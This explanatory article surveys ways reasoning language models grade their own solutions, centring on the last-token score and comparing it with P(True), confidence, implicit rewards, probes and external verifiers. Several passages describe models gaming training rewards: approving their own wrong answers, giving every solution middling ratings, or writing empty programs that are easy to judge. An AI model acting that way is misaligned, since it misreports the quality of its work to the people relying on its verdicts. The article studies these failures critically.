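# The last-token score: how a language model can grade its own reasoning with one extra token, and how this compares with external verifiers

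## Why a reasoning model needs a check on its answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Developers train these models largely on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics, so that a program can mark each attempt right or wrong. For a new problem, there is usually no such program. The solution looks finished whether it is right or wrong, so the reader has to decide whether to trust it. Researchers have tried several kinds of automatic judge, some of which take as much compute to run as the solver. The last-token score, a number the solving model produces at the end of its solution, is among those that take the least.

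### Tokens, logits and the end of a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. To turn logits into probabilities, the software exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, are called log-probabilities.

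The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. They also keep very small probabilities readable. For example, a log-probability of −23 means a probability of about one in ten billion.

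A model stops generating when it produces the end-of-sequence token, which is part of its vocabulary. Developers usually also set a hard cap on length, and a solution that reaches the cap ends without that token, often before any final answer. According to Lambert, when a second model grades the text, its grades for truncated answers become unpredictable, so developers grade only at the end-of-sequence token and penalise answers that never reach it.

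A language model can compute a full set of next-token probabilities after the end-of-sequence token, though these are ordinarily not used. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets its last-token score by reading the log-probability of one chosen, otherwise unused token at that position.

### Training with an answer key

Reinforcement learning lets a model make attempts and then shifts its probabilities towards the attempts that earned a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the name, gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A short script extracts the boxed number and returns 1 because it matches the stored answer. Any other number would get 0. For code, the script runs unit tests instead. In both cases the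 script ignores the intermediate steps, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no errors.

The most common algorithm for turning such rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy, meaning the model in training, samples a group of solutions to the same question. Each solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ and then an advantage, which measures how far it did better or worse than its group:

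$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Yang and colleagues sample eight solutions per question. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for the wrong ones, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving a token's probability further. Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) need an additional network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

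This simplicity has drawbacks. *FIPO* (2026) points out that every token in a solution receives the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or a filler word. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions with lopsided results: if only one of eight solutions is right, it gets +2.65, but if four are right, each gets only +1. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since a lone success on a hard question may be exactly what the model should learn from.

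A model that chases a reward can drift into strange text. Lambert lists repetition, sudden changes of language and tidy-looking mathematics with absurd answers. The traditional safeguard is a penalty on the distance between the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model from before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities on text that the policy writes:

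$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the solution. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it is 0.37 when the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

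Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, because a program that compares answers is harder to fool than a learned grader and because the penalty restricts how far a long training run can explore. The GRPO objective still appears in both forms, with the penalty in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) and without it in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Yang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0 when they train their solvers. Their derivation of the last-token score does start from a KL penalty, but that penalty applies to a hypothetical verification task and has its own coefficient.

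### Who can judge without the key

All of this depends on stored answers, which are available during training but not when the model is in use. Yang and colleagues set out to fix this limitation of RLVR, which produces a better solver but no way to check its answers to new problems. Code is a partial exception, if someone has written tests for the new task. Several kinds of judge could check the answers instead, and they differ in what they need.

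A rule-based checker is the program used in training. Math-Verify, a toolkit from Hugging Face, extracts the final answer and tests whether it is symbolically equivalent to the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. It takes little compute and is mostly reliable, though Yang and colleagues note that such checkers misjudge answers with complicated formats. It can't check an answer without a reference answer.

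An outcome reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to estimate the probability that a solution ends in a correct answer. It is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, and in the standard form every token gets the label of the whole solution. A process reward model instead grades each reasoning step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a false third step, the outcome model is trained to rate every token highly, while the process model is trained to give the third step a low grade. Training a process model therefore requires a person or a procedure to label the individual steps.

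Both are discriminative verifiers, which read a solution once and output numbers. A generative verifier writes out reasoning about the solution and then gives a verdict. It can catch errors that a single reading misses, but it often takes about as much compute as solving the problem again. Any of these models is an external verifier if it is separate from the solver.

The model that wrote a solution can also grade it. In a written self-check, the model is given its solution in a second prompt and writes a verdict. This requires a second round of generation, which the last-token score avoids.

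### Choosing among several answers

A judge is most obviously useful when the solver makes several attempts. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual rules for picking one final answer. Majority voting takes the answer that occurs most often and needs no judge. Best-of-N takes the answer from the highest-scoring of N solutions. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and takes the answer with the largest total.

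Suppose a model makes five attempts at Lambert's question about the primes below 20, and in three of them it wrongly counts 1 as a prime. A judge scores each attempt between 0 and 1:

| Attempt | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 78 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 78 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 77 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 77 | 0.7 |

Majority voting returns 78, by three votes to two. Best-of-N also returns 78, because the judge gave the first attempt the highest score. Weighted voting gives 78 a total of 1.2 and 77 a total of 1.5, so only it returns the right answer. But the margin is small. If the fifth attempt had scored 0.3, the total for 77 would have been 1.1 and all three rules would have returned 78.

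The example is built to favour weighted voting, but measurements by Montgomery and colleagues also support it. They sampled solutions from a 32-billion-parameter open model and scored them with a discriminative verifier of 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is largely too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, a single attempt was right 51.9 percent of the time. With 32 attempts, majority voting reached 66.6 percent, best-of-N 60.8 and weighted voting 68.8. Best-of-N also lost to majority voting on two other mathematics benchmarks and narrowly beat it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so one wrong solution with a very high score can make it fail, and more attempts make such a solution more likely.

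So most of the gain over a single attempt came from majority voting. To add to that gain, a judge has to reject the majority answer when it is wrong and still accept it when it is right, which is hard. No judge can help if none of the attempts is correct. This may partly explain why, as Lambert reports, several documented recipes for open reasoning models use majority voting, while scoring models had not become common in them as of 2026.

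### How to grade a judge

The obvious measure of a judge is the share of its verdicts that are correct, and it can mislead badly. Take 100 solutions to hard problems, of which 15 are right. A judge that rejects everything is correct 85 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues instead report what may be called balanced F1: the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions, $a$, and its accuracy on incorrect ones, $b$:

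$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

(Balanced F1 differs from the more familiar F1 score, which combines precision and recall.) The judge that rejects everything has $a = 0$ and scores 0. A judge that approves 3 of the 15 right solutions and rejects 80 of the 85 wrong ones has a plain accuracy of 83 percent but a balanced F1 of 33, because $a$ is 20 percent and $b$ is 94 percent. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary GRPO training. When they asked it for written verdicts on its own AIME 2025 solutions, its plain accuracy was 78.9 percent and its balanced F1 was 28.1.

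Balanced F1 needs a cut-off, which is 0.5 for the last-token score, and it pools solutions to different questions. Because of this pooling, a score can have a high balanced F1 and still be no help in choosing between two answers to the same question. For example, a score might depend only on whether the question is easy, giving 0.9 to every solution of an easy question and 0.1 to every solution of a hard one. If 90% of the easy-question solutions and 10% of the hard-question solutions are correct, and there are equally many of each, its balanced F1 is 90.

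Within-question AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability. It is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one to the same question, and guessing gives 0.5. The table above has two correct and three incorrect attempts, which make six pairs. Both correct attempts outscore the second and third incorrect ones but not the first, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67. The easy-question detector scores 0.5. Yang and colleagues average this measure over questions and discard any question whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, since it has no pairs to compare.

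Neither measure shows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of being correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, does this by comparing scores with actual results. The evaluator groups solutions with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct solutions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If ten solutions score 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten more score 0.3 and four are right, the gap is 0.1, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.15. A low ECE matters to someone who wants to accept answers when the risk of error is low enough and send the others to a person. However, a judge can have a low ECE without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones. On a test where 60 percent of solutions are right, a judge that scores every solution 0.6 has an ECE of zero and a within-question AUROC of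 0.5.

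## Ways a model can score its own answer

The last-token score is one of several ways to get a model to evaluate its own solution. These methods differ in whether they require additional training, whether they need a second prompt, and how many tokens the model has to process beyond the solution.

| Signal | Where the number or verdict comes from | Special training | Second prompt | Extra tokens |
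|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probability of "True" or "Yes" after a question about the solution | None | Yes | The prompt, plus one |
| Token confidence | Average log-probability of the solution's own tokens | None | No | None |
| Implicit reward | Log-ratio of policy to reference model, summed over the solution | None beyond ordinary RL | No | None, but the reference model must read the solution |
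| Written self-check | A verdict in words | Optional, but weak without it | Usually | A whole written verdict |
| Hidden-state probe | A small classifier on the model's internal vector | The classifier | No | None |
| Special-token readout | A small network on the model's response to an added token | An adapter and the network | No | One per reading |
| Last-token score | Log-probability of one unused token after the end | The solver itself | No | At most one |

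Most of the results below come from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics tests that are largely too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. The results are good enough for comparing the methods, but they are weak evidence of how well any method would work on a frontier model.

### Asking the model whether it was right

The simplest method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the score, which they called P(True). The model needs no extra training for this and writes no reasoning, because the software only reads one probability.

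Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested a recent version. Their second prompt contains the question, the solution and some grading rules, and it breaks off after the word "Verdict". The next token is then almost always a tick or a cross, and the score is the odds of one against the other:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{tick}}}{p_{\text{cross}}}$$

The paper also gives the score as $p_{\text{tick}}/(p_{\text{tick}} + p_{\text{cross}})$. Both forms rank solutions in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't affect best-of-N. It matters a lot in weighted voting, because a tick probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, while 0.9 means odds of only 9. If the odds are used as weights, one solution at 0.99 outvotes ten at 0.9.

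Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These were the base model, with pretraining only, and the chat model. Each version graded its own solutions. On both, the tick-or-cross score had a higher within-question AUROC than any of the three scores computed from the probabilities of the text itself. It was also the most reliable weight in a vote.

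The score can also guide how a model writes solutions. A form of Markov chain Monte Carlo cuts a solution at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts the new version with probability $\min(1, s_{\text{new}}/s_{\text{old}})$. Ten rounds raised the base model's single-attempt accuracy from 48.8 to 55.2 percent. The chat model's accuracy rose only from 80.1 to 81.5 percent, perhaps because instruction tuning had already concentrated its probability on correct answers.

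A weakness of P(True) is that the model has to judge its answer immediately, without working anything out. Cheng and colleagues tried putting meaningless filler before the verdict, such as a countdown from 50 to 1, which gives the model more positions to compute over. When only the top-scored solution counted, the choice of filler changed the result by about 9 points on the base model and 3 on the chat model. It made no significant difference to the AUROC or to votes. The filler therefore seems to help find one good solution but not rank the rest, at least for this one small model.

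### How predictable the solution was

A cheaper signal is already available when the solution ends. The software has computed a probability for every token it drew, and the geometric mean of these probabilities measures how predictable the model found its own text:

$$s(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution. If the average log-probability is −0.2, the score is 0.82. The score requires no training, second prompt or extra token.

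But predictable text can still be wrong, and one bad step hardly changes the average log-probability. Suppose a typical token in a 2,000-token solution has probability 0.8, but the model draws one with probability 0.05 at the decisive step. That lowers the average by about 0.0014. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, average log-probability was a weak way to rank the base model's solutions and nearly useless for ranking the chat model's.

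Researchers have therefore tried to use token probabilities more selectively. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) introduced DeepConf, which discards low-confidence solutions before the vote and can base its confidence on the end of each solution alone. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang et al., 2026) tested DeepConf on 128 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaging confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf raised the accuracy of voting from 75.4 to 77.8 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 66.5 to 66.8 percent on the 2025 AIME.

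It did much worse at picking a single solution. Taking the most confident of the 128 solutions gave 43.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, below the 46.7 percent that a single random attempt gets. The solutions it picked averaged about 9,300 tokens, against 5,400 for those picked by the trained verifier that Zhuang and colleagues propose. This is possibly because the last part of a very long solution often repeats earlier text, which makes that part easy to predict even when the solution is wrong.

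### The implicit reward

After reinforcement learning, a model can also score a solution without a separate verifier, by comparing the probability it now gives the solution with the probability it gave before training. If training raised the probability of good solutions, this comparison should show which solutions are good.

For training with a KL penalty, this idea has an exact form. Among all possible policies, the one that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

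$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each right solution by $e^2$, or about 7.4, leaves the wrong ones alone and then rescales everything. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

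$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the question, so one can compare two solutions to the same question using only the first term, which is the implicit reward.

In the ideal case, all right solutions to a question have the same implicit reward, whether they are 500 tokens long or 5,000. Real policies don't behave like this. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token:

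$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

When the policy wrote the text, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Training also changes phrasing and layout, and each change adds a little to the sum even though it is unrelated to correctness. If the average term is 0.1, the sum is about 100 after 1,000 tokens and about 300 after 3,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, the sums for a right and a wrong solution should differ by only 2.

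Yang and colleagues plotted the running total for 32 solutions to one AIME 2024 problem. The solver was Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, and the reference was Qwen2.5-7B, the base model from which the solver was trained by reinforcement learning. The total rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, so this drift tends to raise their scores more. A plot for a single problem can't show how often the implicit reward picks a wrong solution, but the argument from the KL divergence doesn't depend on the problem.

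According to Yang and colleagues, trying to fix this by training the implicit reward to equal the true reward damages the model's ability to solve problems, because the true reward differs from the implicit one by $\beta \log Z(x)$ and the training ignores this term. Many developers also no longer use a KL penalty, and without one the formula for the ideal policy doesn't hold. The last-token score uses the same log-ratio but at only one position, so it has no sum that grows with length.

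### Verdicts in words

All these signals depend on the model's existing ability to judge solutions, which ordinary reinforcement learning on solutions does little to improve. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overconfidence, as models trained this way tend to approve their own wrong answers. The natural remedy is to reward correct verdicts too, since the program that marks the solution can also mark the verdict.

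*Trust, but verify* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts in a method called RISE. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the model first solves the problem. A separate prompt then gives it the question and its solution and asks for a short analysis and a rating, which is 1 for a correct solution, −0.5 for an incorrect one and −1 if the final answer is missing. Both the solution and the rating earn rewards. The drawback is that the model has to generate more text. With $k$ solutions per question and $m$ ratings of each, it generates $k(1+m)$ texts, so eight solutions with one rating each take sixteen generations instead of eight.

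FABSVer gets rid of the second prompt. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a check of the answer, all in one generation, and the check ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect". The reward depends on both parts:

| Solution | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Output in the wrong format also earns 0. Pan and colleagues chose these values so that a right solution always earns more than a wrong one, but the values also favour the verdict "Correct". If a finished solution has probability $p$ of being right, writing "Correct" earns $p$ on average, while writing "Incorrect" earns $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$. "Correct" earns more whenever $p$ is above one third, so a model that maximised this reward would approve a solution with only a 40 percent chance of being right.

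They trained three Qwen2.5 base models on the harder part of the MATH dataset and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the averages, in percent. The last column, calculated from the solving accuracy, shows how often a model would be right if it wrote "Incorrect" under every answer.

| Model size | Training | Solving accuracy | Verdict accuracy | Always "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
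| 1.5B | Solving only | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| 1.5B | RISE | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 1.5B | FABSVer | 26.6 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 3B | Solving only | 32.5 | 35.8 | 67.5 |
| 3B | RISE | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 3B | FABSVer | 33.9 | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| 7B | Solving only | 41.7 | 46.6 | 58.3 |
| 7B | RISE | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| 7B | FABSVer | 44.1 | 73.7 | 55.9 |

A model that always approved its own work would have a verdict accuracy equal to its solving accuracy, and the models trained only on solving come close to that. FABSVer has higher verdict accuracy than RISE at every size, with 51 to 71 percent of the training time. But these are plain accuracies, so a model that gets most problems wrong can score well by always writing "Incorrect". At 1.5 billion parameters, FABSVer's 79.8 is only 6 points better than constant rejection, and RISE's 74.5 is slightly worse than rejecting all of its own answers.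 On the 2024 AIME, the small FABSVer model solves 4.6 percent of the problems and its verdicts are 91.7 percent accurate, while constant rejection would be about 95 percent accurate. At 7 billion parameters, the verdict accuracy is lower but 18 points above constant rejection.

The training curves fit this account of easy strategies. Early on, the models approved nearly everything, and the verdict reward rose simply because more of the solutions were right. The verdicts themselves began to improve only when solving accuracy levelled off. Pan and colleagues also found that replacing the reference model with the current policy every four epochs, which resets the KL penalty to zero, raised verdict accuracy by 1.7 to 6.2 points, depending on model size.

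Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and trained models on verdicts alone. At each step the model writes eight solutions to each of 128 questions, and a program marks them. The training software throws out malformed solutions and questions where none of the solutions is right, then picks 128 solutions from a wide range of questions, half of them right and half wrong. The model judges these in a second prompt and gets a reward only for correct judgements. Because of the even split, it can't do better than chance by approving or rejecting everything.

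After 1,000 steps, the models trained on verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained on solutions for the same number of steps. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 21.7 percent with training on verdicts and 20.2 percent with training on solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.4 and 38.9 percent. Training on verdicts also led to far shorter solutions, which averaged 1,152 tokens for the larger model, compared with 4,458 after training on solutions.

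It is easy to read too much into this result, because the models were instruction-tuned and could already solve many of the problems. With majority voting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2 percent on MATH500 before either kind of training, 54.2 after training on solutions, and 55.2 after training on verdicts. Neither kind of training changed the score much, so it isn't surprising that the two results were close.

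The effect on judging is clearer. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Training on verdicts raised the smallest model's judging accuracy from 45.6 to 62.3 percent, while training on solutions left it at 46.0. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result, 69.5 and 68.8 percent, up from 64.5. Adding written self-checks to majority voting raised the smallest model's MATH500 accuracy from 55.2 to 56.4 percent after training on verdicts, but lowered it from 54.2 to 53.0 after training on solutions. The reported gain on the 2025 AIME, from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, is one problem out of thirty.

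Models trained by alternating between solving and judging were the best solvers, averaging 22.7 percent for the smallest model and 40.3 percent for the largest. Chen and colleagues note that the judging adds computation to training, and they didn't test models above 7 billion parameters.

### Comparing solutions instead of grading them

A written grade can also fail by giving the same score to several candidate solutions. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models rated their own programs one at a time, from 1 to 10. On one problem, 12 of the 16 candidates got a 10, although only 4 were correct, so the scores were useless for choosing among those 12.

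Their alternative is to show the model two of its solutions together and have it rate both. Comparing all 120 pairs of 16 solutions would take a lot of compute, so V1 runs something like a chess tournament. It first compares each solution with a minimum number of others, then mostly pairs solutions with similar records, since those comparisons are the most informative. A win with ratings of 9 and 2 counts for up to seven times as much as a win with 6 and 5. Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons for 16 solutions.

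On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1 percent when it chose answers by rating each one individually and 73.3 percent when it chose by comparing them. Comparison also helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3 percent of the bugs, choosing by individual ratings fixed 28.3 percent, and comparing patches fixed 33.3 percent. A good judge matters more here than in mathematics because two working patches rarely look the same, which rules out majority voting.

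Unlike the last-token score, a tournament between solutions can't help someone decide whether to trust a single answer. It needs at least two solutions, and it produces a winner even if all of them are wrong.

Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and compare them at the same time, and they describe two ways this can go wrong. The model can learn to give every solution a middling rating, which is never badly wrong. If both programs in a training pair can be wrong, it can also learn to write empty programs, which are very easy to judge. To prevent this, V1 only rewards ratings within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only uses pairs with at least one correct program. Under the first rule, if a solution has a 70 percent chance of being right, the model earns the most reward on average by rating it 1 rather than 0.7, so one shouldn't treat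 the ratings as probabilities.

### Reading the model's internal state

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden state whether its solution is right. A hidden state is the long vector that each layer of a language model produces at every token, and the model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state. Probing leaves the solver unchanged and requires it to process no additional tokens, whereas a written verdict takes many. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such probes. According to Zhuang and colleagues' summary, it showed that the hidden states contain information about correctness that can help decide when to stop reasoning early.

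Zhuang and colleagues argue that the last hidden state is too narrow a source of information. Their method, One-Token Verification (OTV), uses the larger key-value cache that the model already builds. For each token, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which are stored in this cache. When the model processes a later token, the attention mechanism in each layer computes a query for that token, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The cache holds a separate record of every token at every layer, whereas the last hidden state is a single vector shaped for predicting the next token.

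OTV starts from a finished solver and freezes its weights. It adds an adapter of a common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which consists of two thin matrices $R$ and $S$ next to an existing weight matrix $W$:

$$\text{output} = (W + m\,RS)\,x$$

The adapter is small. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains 131,000. The switch $m$ is 0 when the model is solving and 1 when it is verifying. The adapter therefore leaves the solver unchanged.

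To get a score, the software inserts a special token, the "token of truth", after the solution or anywhere within it. With the adapter switched on, this token's queries attend to the stored keys and values at every layer. The adapter can learn queries that pick out whatever is relevant to correctness, such as a step where the calculation went wrong. A small three-layer network, the regression head, then turns the token's last hidden state into a score between 0 and 1. Scoring takes one pass of the model over one token.

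Zhuang and colleagues wanted a score at every point in the solution, but their training data only says whether the final answer was right. So they made up targets in between. With $y = 1$ for a right solution, $y = 0$ for a wrong one, and $T$ tokens in total, the target after $t$ tokens is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

For a correct solution of 1,000 tokens, the target rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.75 after 500 tokens and 1 at the end. For a wrong solution, it falls from 0.5 to 0. Training adjusts the adapter and the head to minimize the average squared difference between score and target. The model can compute the scores at all positions of a solution in a single pass, using a mask that limits each special token to the part before it.

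These targets can't be literally true, since a solution may go wrong in its first line or its last. What a verifier trained on squared error learns is the average target over all the solutions that could follow from the present point. If $V$ is the chance that the solution will end up right, and right and wrong solutions have the same length, this average is

$$0.5 + (V - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Halfway through a solution with an 80 percent chance of success, the ideal score is therefore 0.65, and it equals the chance of success only at the end. Short solutions have an advantage over long ones. After 500 tokens, the target for a right solution is 0.75 if it ends at 1,000 tokens and 0.56 if it ends at 4,000. Zhuang and colleagues see this as useful for saving tokens. The rising targets may not be essential, however. With constant targets of 1 or 0, voting accuracy with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the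 2024 AIME was 81.4 percent, compared with 83.3 percent with rising targets.

The main test used 128 sampled solutions per problem. The OTV score was averaged over the last 100 tokens of each solution, the lowest-scoring half was dropped, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among the rest, weighted by score. The other scores went through the same procedure. The "yes/no self-query" in the table is a form of P(True), in which the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The external verifiers were five existing reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the table shows the best one in each column.

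| Percent correct | Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Qwen3-4B, AIME25 | Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | DAPO-32B, AIME24 | DAPO-32B, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60.3 | 46.7 | 26.3 | 19.3 | 51.8 | 36.4 |
| Majority voting | 75.4 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 28.4 | 66.7 | 41.8 |
| DeepConf | 77.8 | 66.8 | 45.7 | 31.9 | 66.8 | 44.8 |
| Yes/no self-query | 79.1 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 32.7 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
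| Best external verifier | 78.2 | 66.7 | 45.1 | 29.5 | 67.5 | 48.2 |
| OTV | 83.3 | 69.3 | 46.6 | 33.9 | 70.8 | 49.6 |
| At least one of 128 right | 91.5 | 83.1 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 83.8 | 68.8 |

OTV comes first in all six columns, which is better evidence than any single margin. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. OTV's lead over the self-query in the first column is a little more than one problem, and its lead over DeepConf in the third is about a quarter of a problem. Averaging the results over 64 runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems, because the runs all draw from the same pool of 256 solutions per problem.

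The comparison with the external verifiers is also uneven because OTV was trained on solutions from the model it was grading, while the ready-made external verifiers were trained on other models' solutions. OTV's advantage could come from its access to the solver's internal state or from more suitable training data. Training an external verifier on the same solutions would help separate these two explanations.

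OTV works less well for picking a single solution. Taking the highest-scoring of 128 solutions from Qwen3-4B gave 53.9 percent accuracy on the 2025 AIME, below majority voting and below the 66.5 percent that Math-Shepherd, an older external verifier, reached with the same method. OTV's advertised saving of up to 90 percent of the tokens comes from dropping unpromising solutions before they finish, which also lowers accuracy. When the software dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions every 300 tokens until one was left, accuracy was 67.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and 49.0 percent on the 2025 AIME. Both results are better than a single attempt but well below a full majority vote.

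Zhuang and colleagues also tested their claim about the last hidden state. They trained only the regression head on the frozen solver's last hidden state, without the adapter or a special token to search the cache. This probe did worse than OTV in voting on both AIME tests. Because OTV both searches the cache and trains more weights, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain. The number of weights seems to matter, since larger adapters gave better votes, though rank 16 was enough for much of the improvement.

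This result doesn't necessarily apply to the last-token score, although that score also depends only on the last hidden state. The probe reads the hidden state of a frozen solver, whereas Yang and colleagues train the solver itself, so every layer can learn to carry information about correctness forward to the final position.

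## The last-token score and the argument behind it

The last-token score is a log-probability on a new scale. After the policy has ended its solution $y$ to a question $x$ with the end-of-sequence token, the software runs the model on that token and looks up the log-probability of the marker token $z_c$ as the next one. The score is

$$r_s = \beta_v\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x, y) - c_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

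The constant $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the marker's average log-probability under the reference model, and $\beta_v$ sets the scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues use $\beta_v = 0.1$ and $c_{\mathrm{ref}} = -23$:

| Log-probability of the marker | Probability of the marker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −23 | 1 in 10 billion | 0 |
| −18 | 1 in 66 million | 0.5 |
| −13 | 1 in 440,000 | 1 |

A score above 0.5 counts as "correct". Even at a score of 1, the marker is a very unlikely next token, and the software never samples it because the solution has already ended. For the Qwen models, the marker is a token that normally signals an image, so it has no use in a text-only model. For OctoThinker-3B, a relative of Llama 3.2, the marker is one of the vocabulary's reserved tokens, and $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −25.

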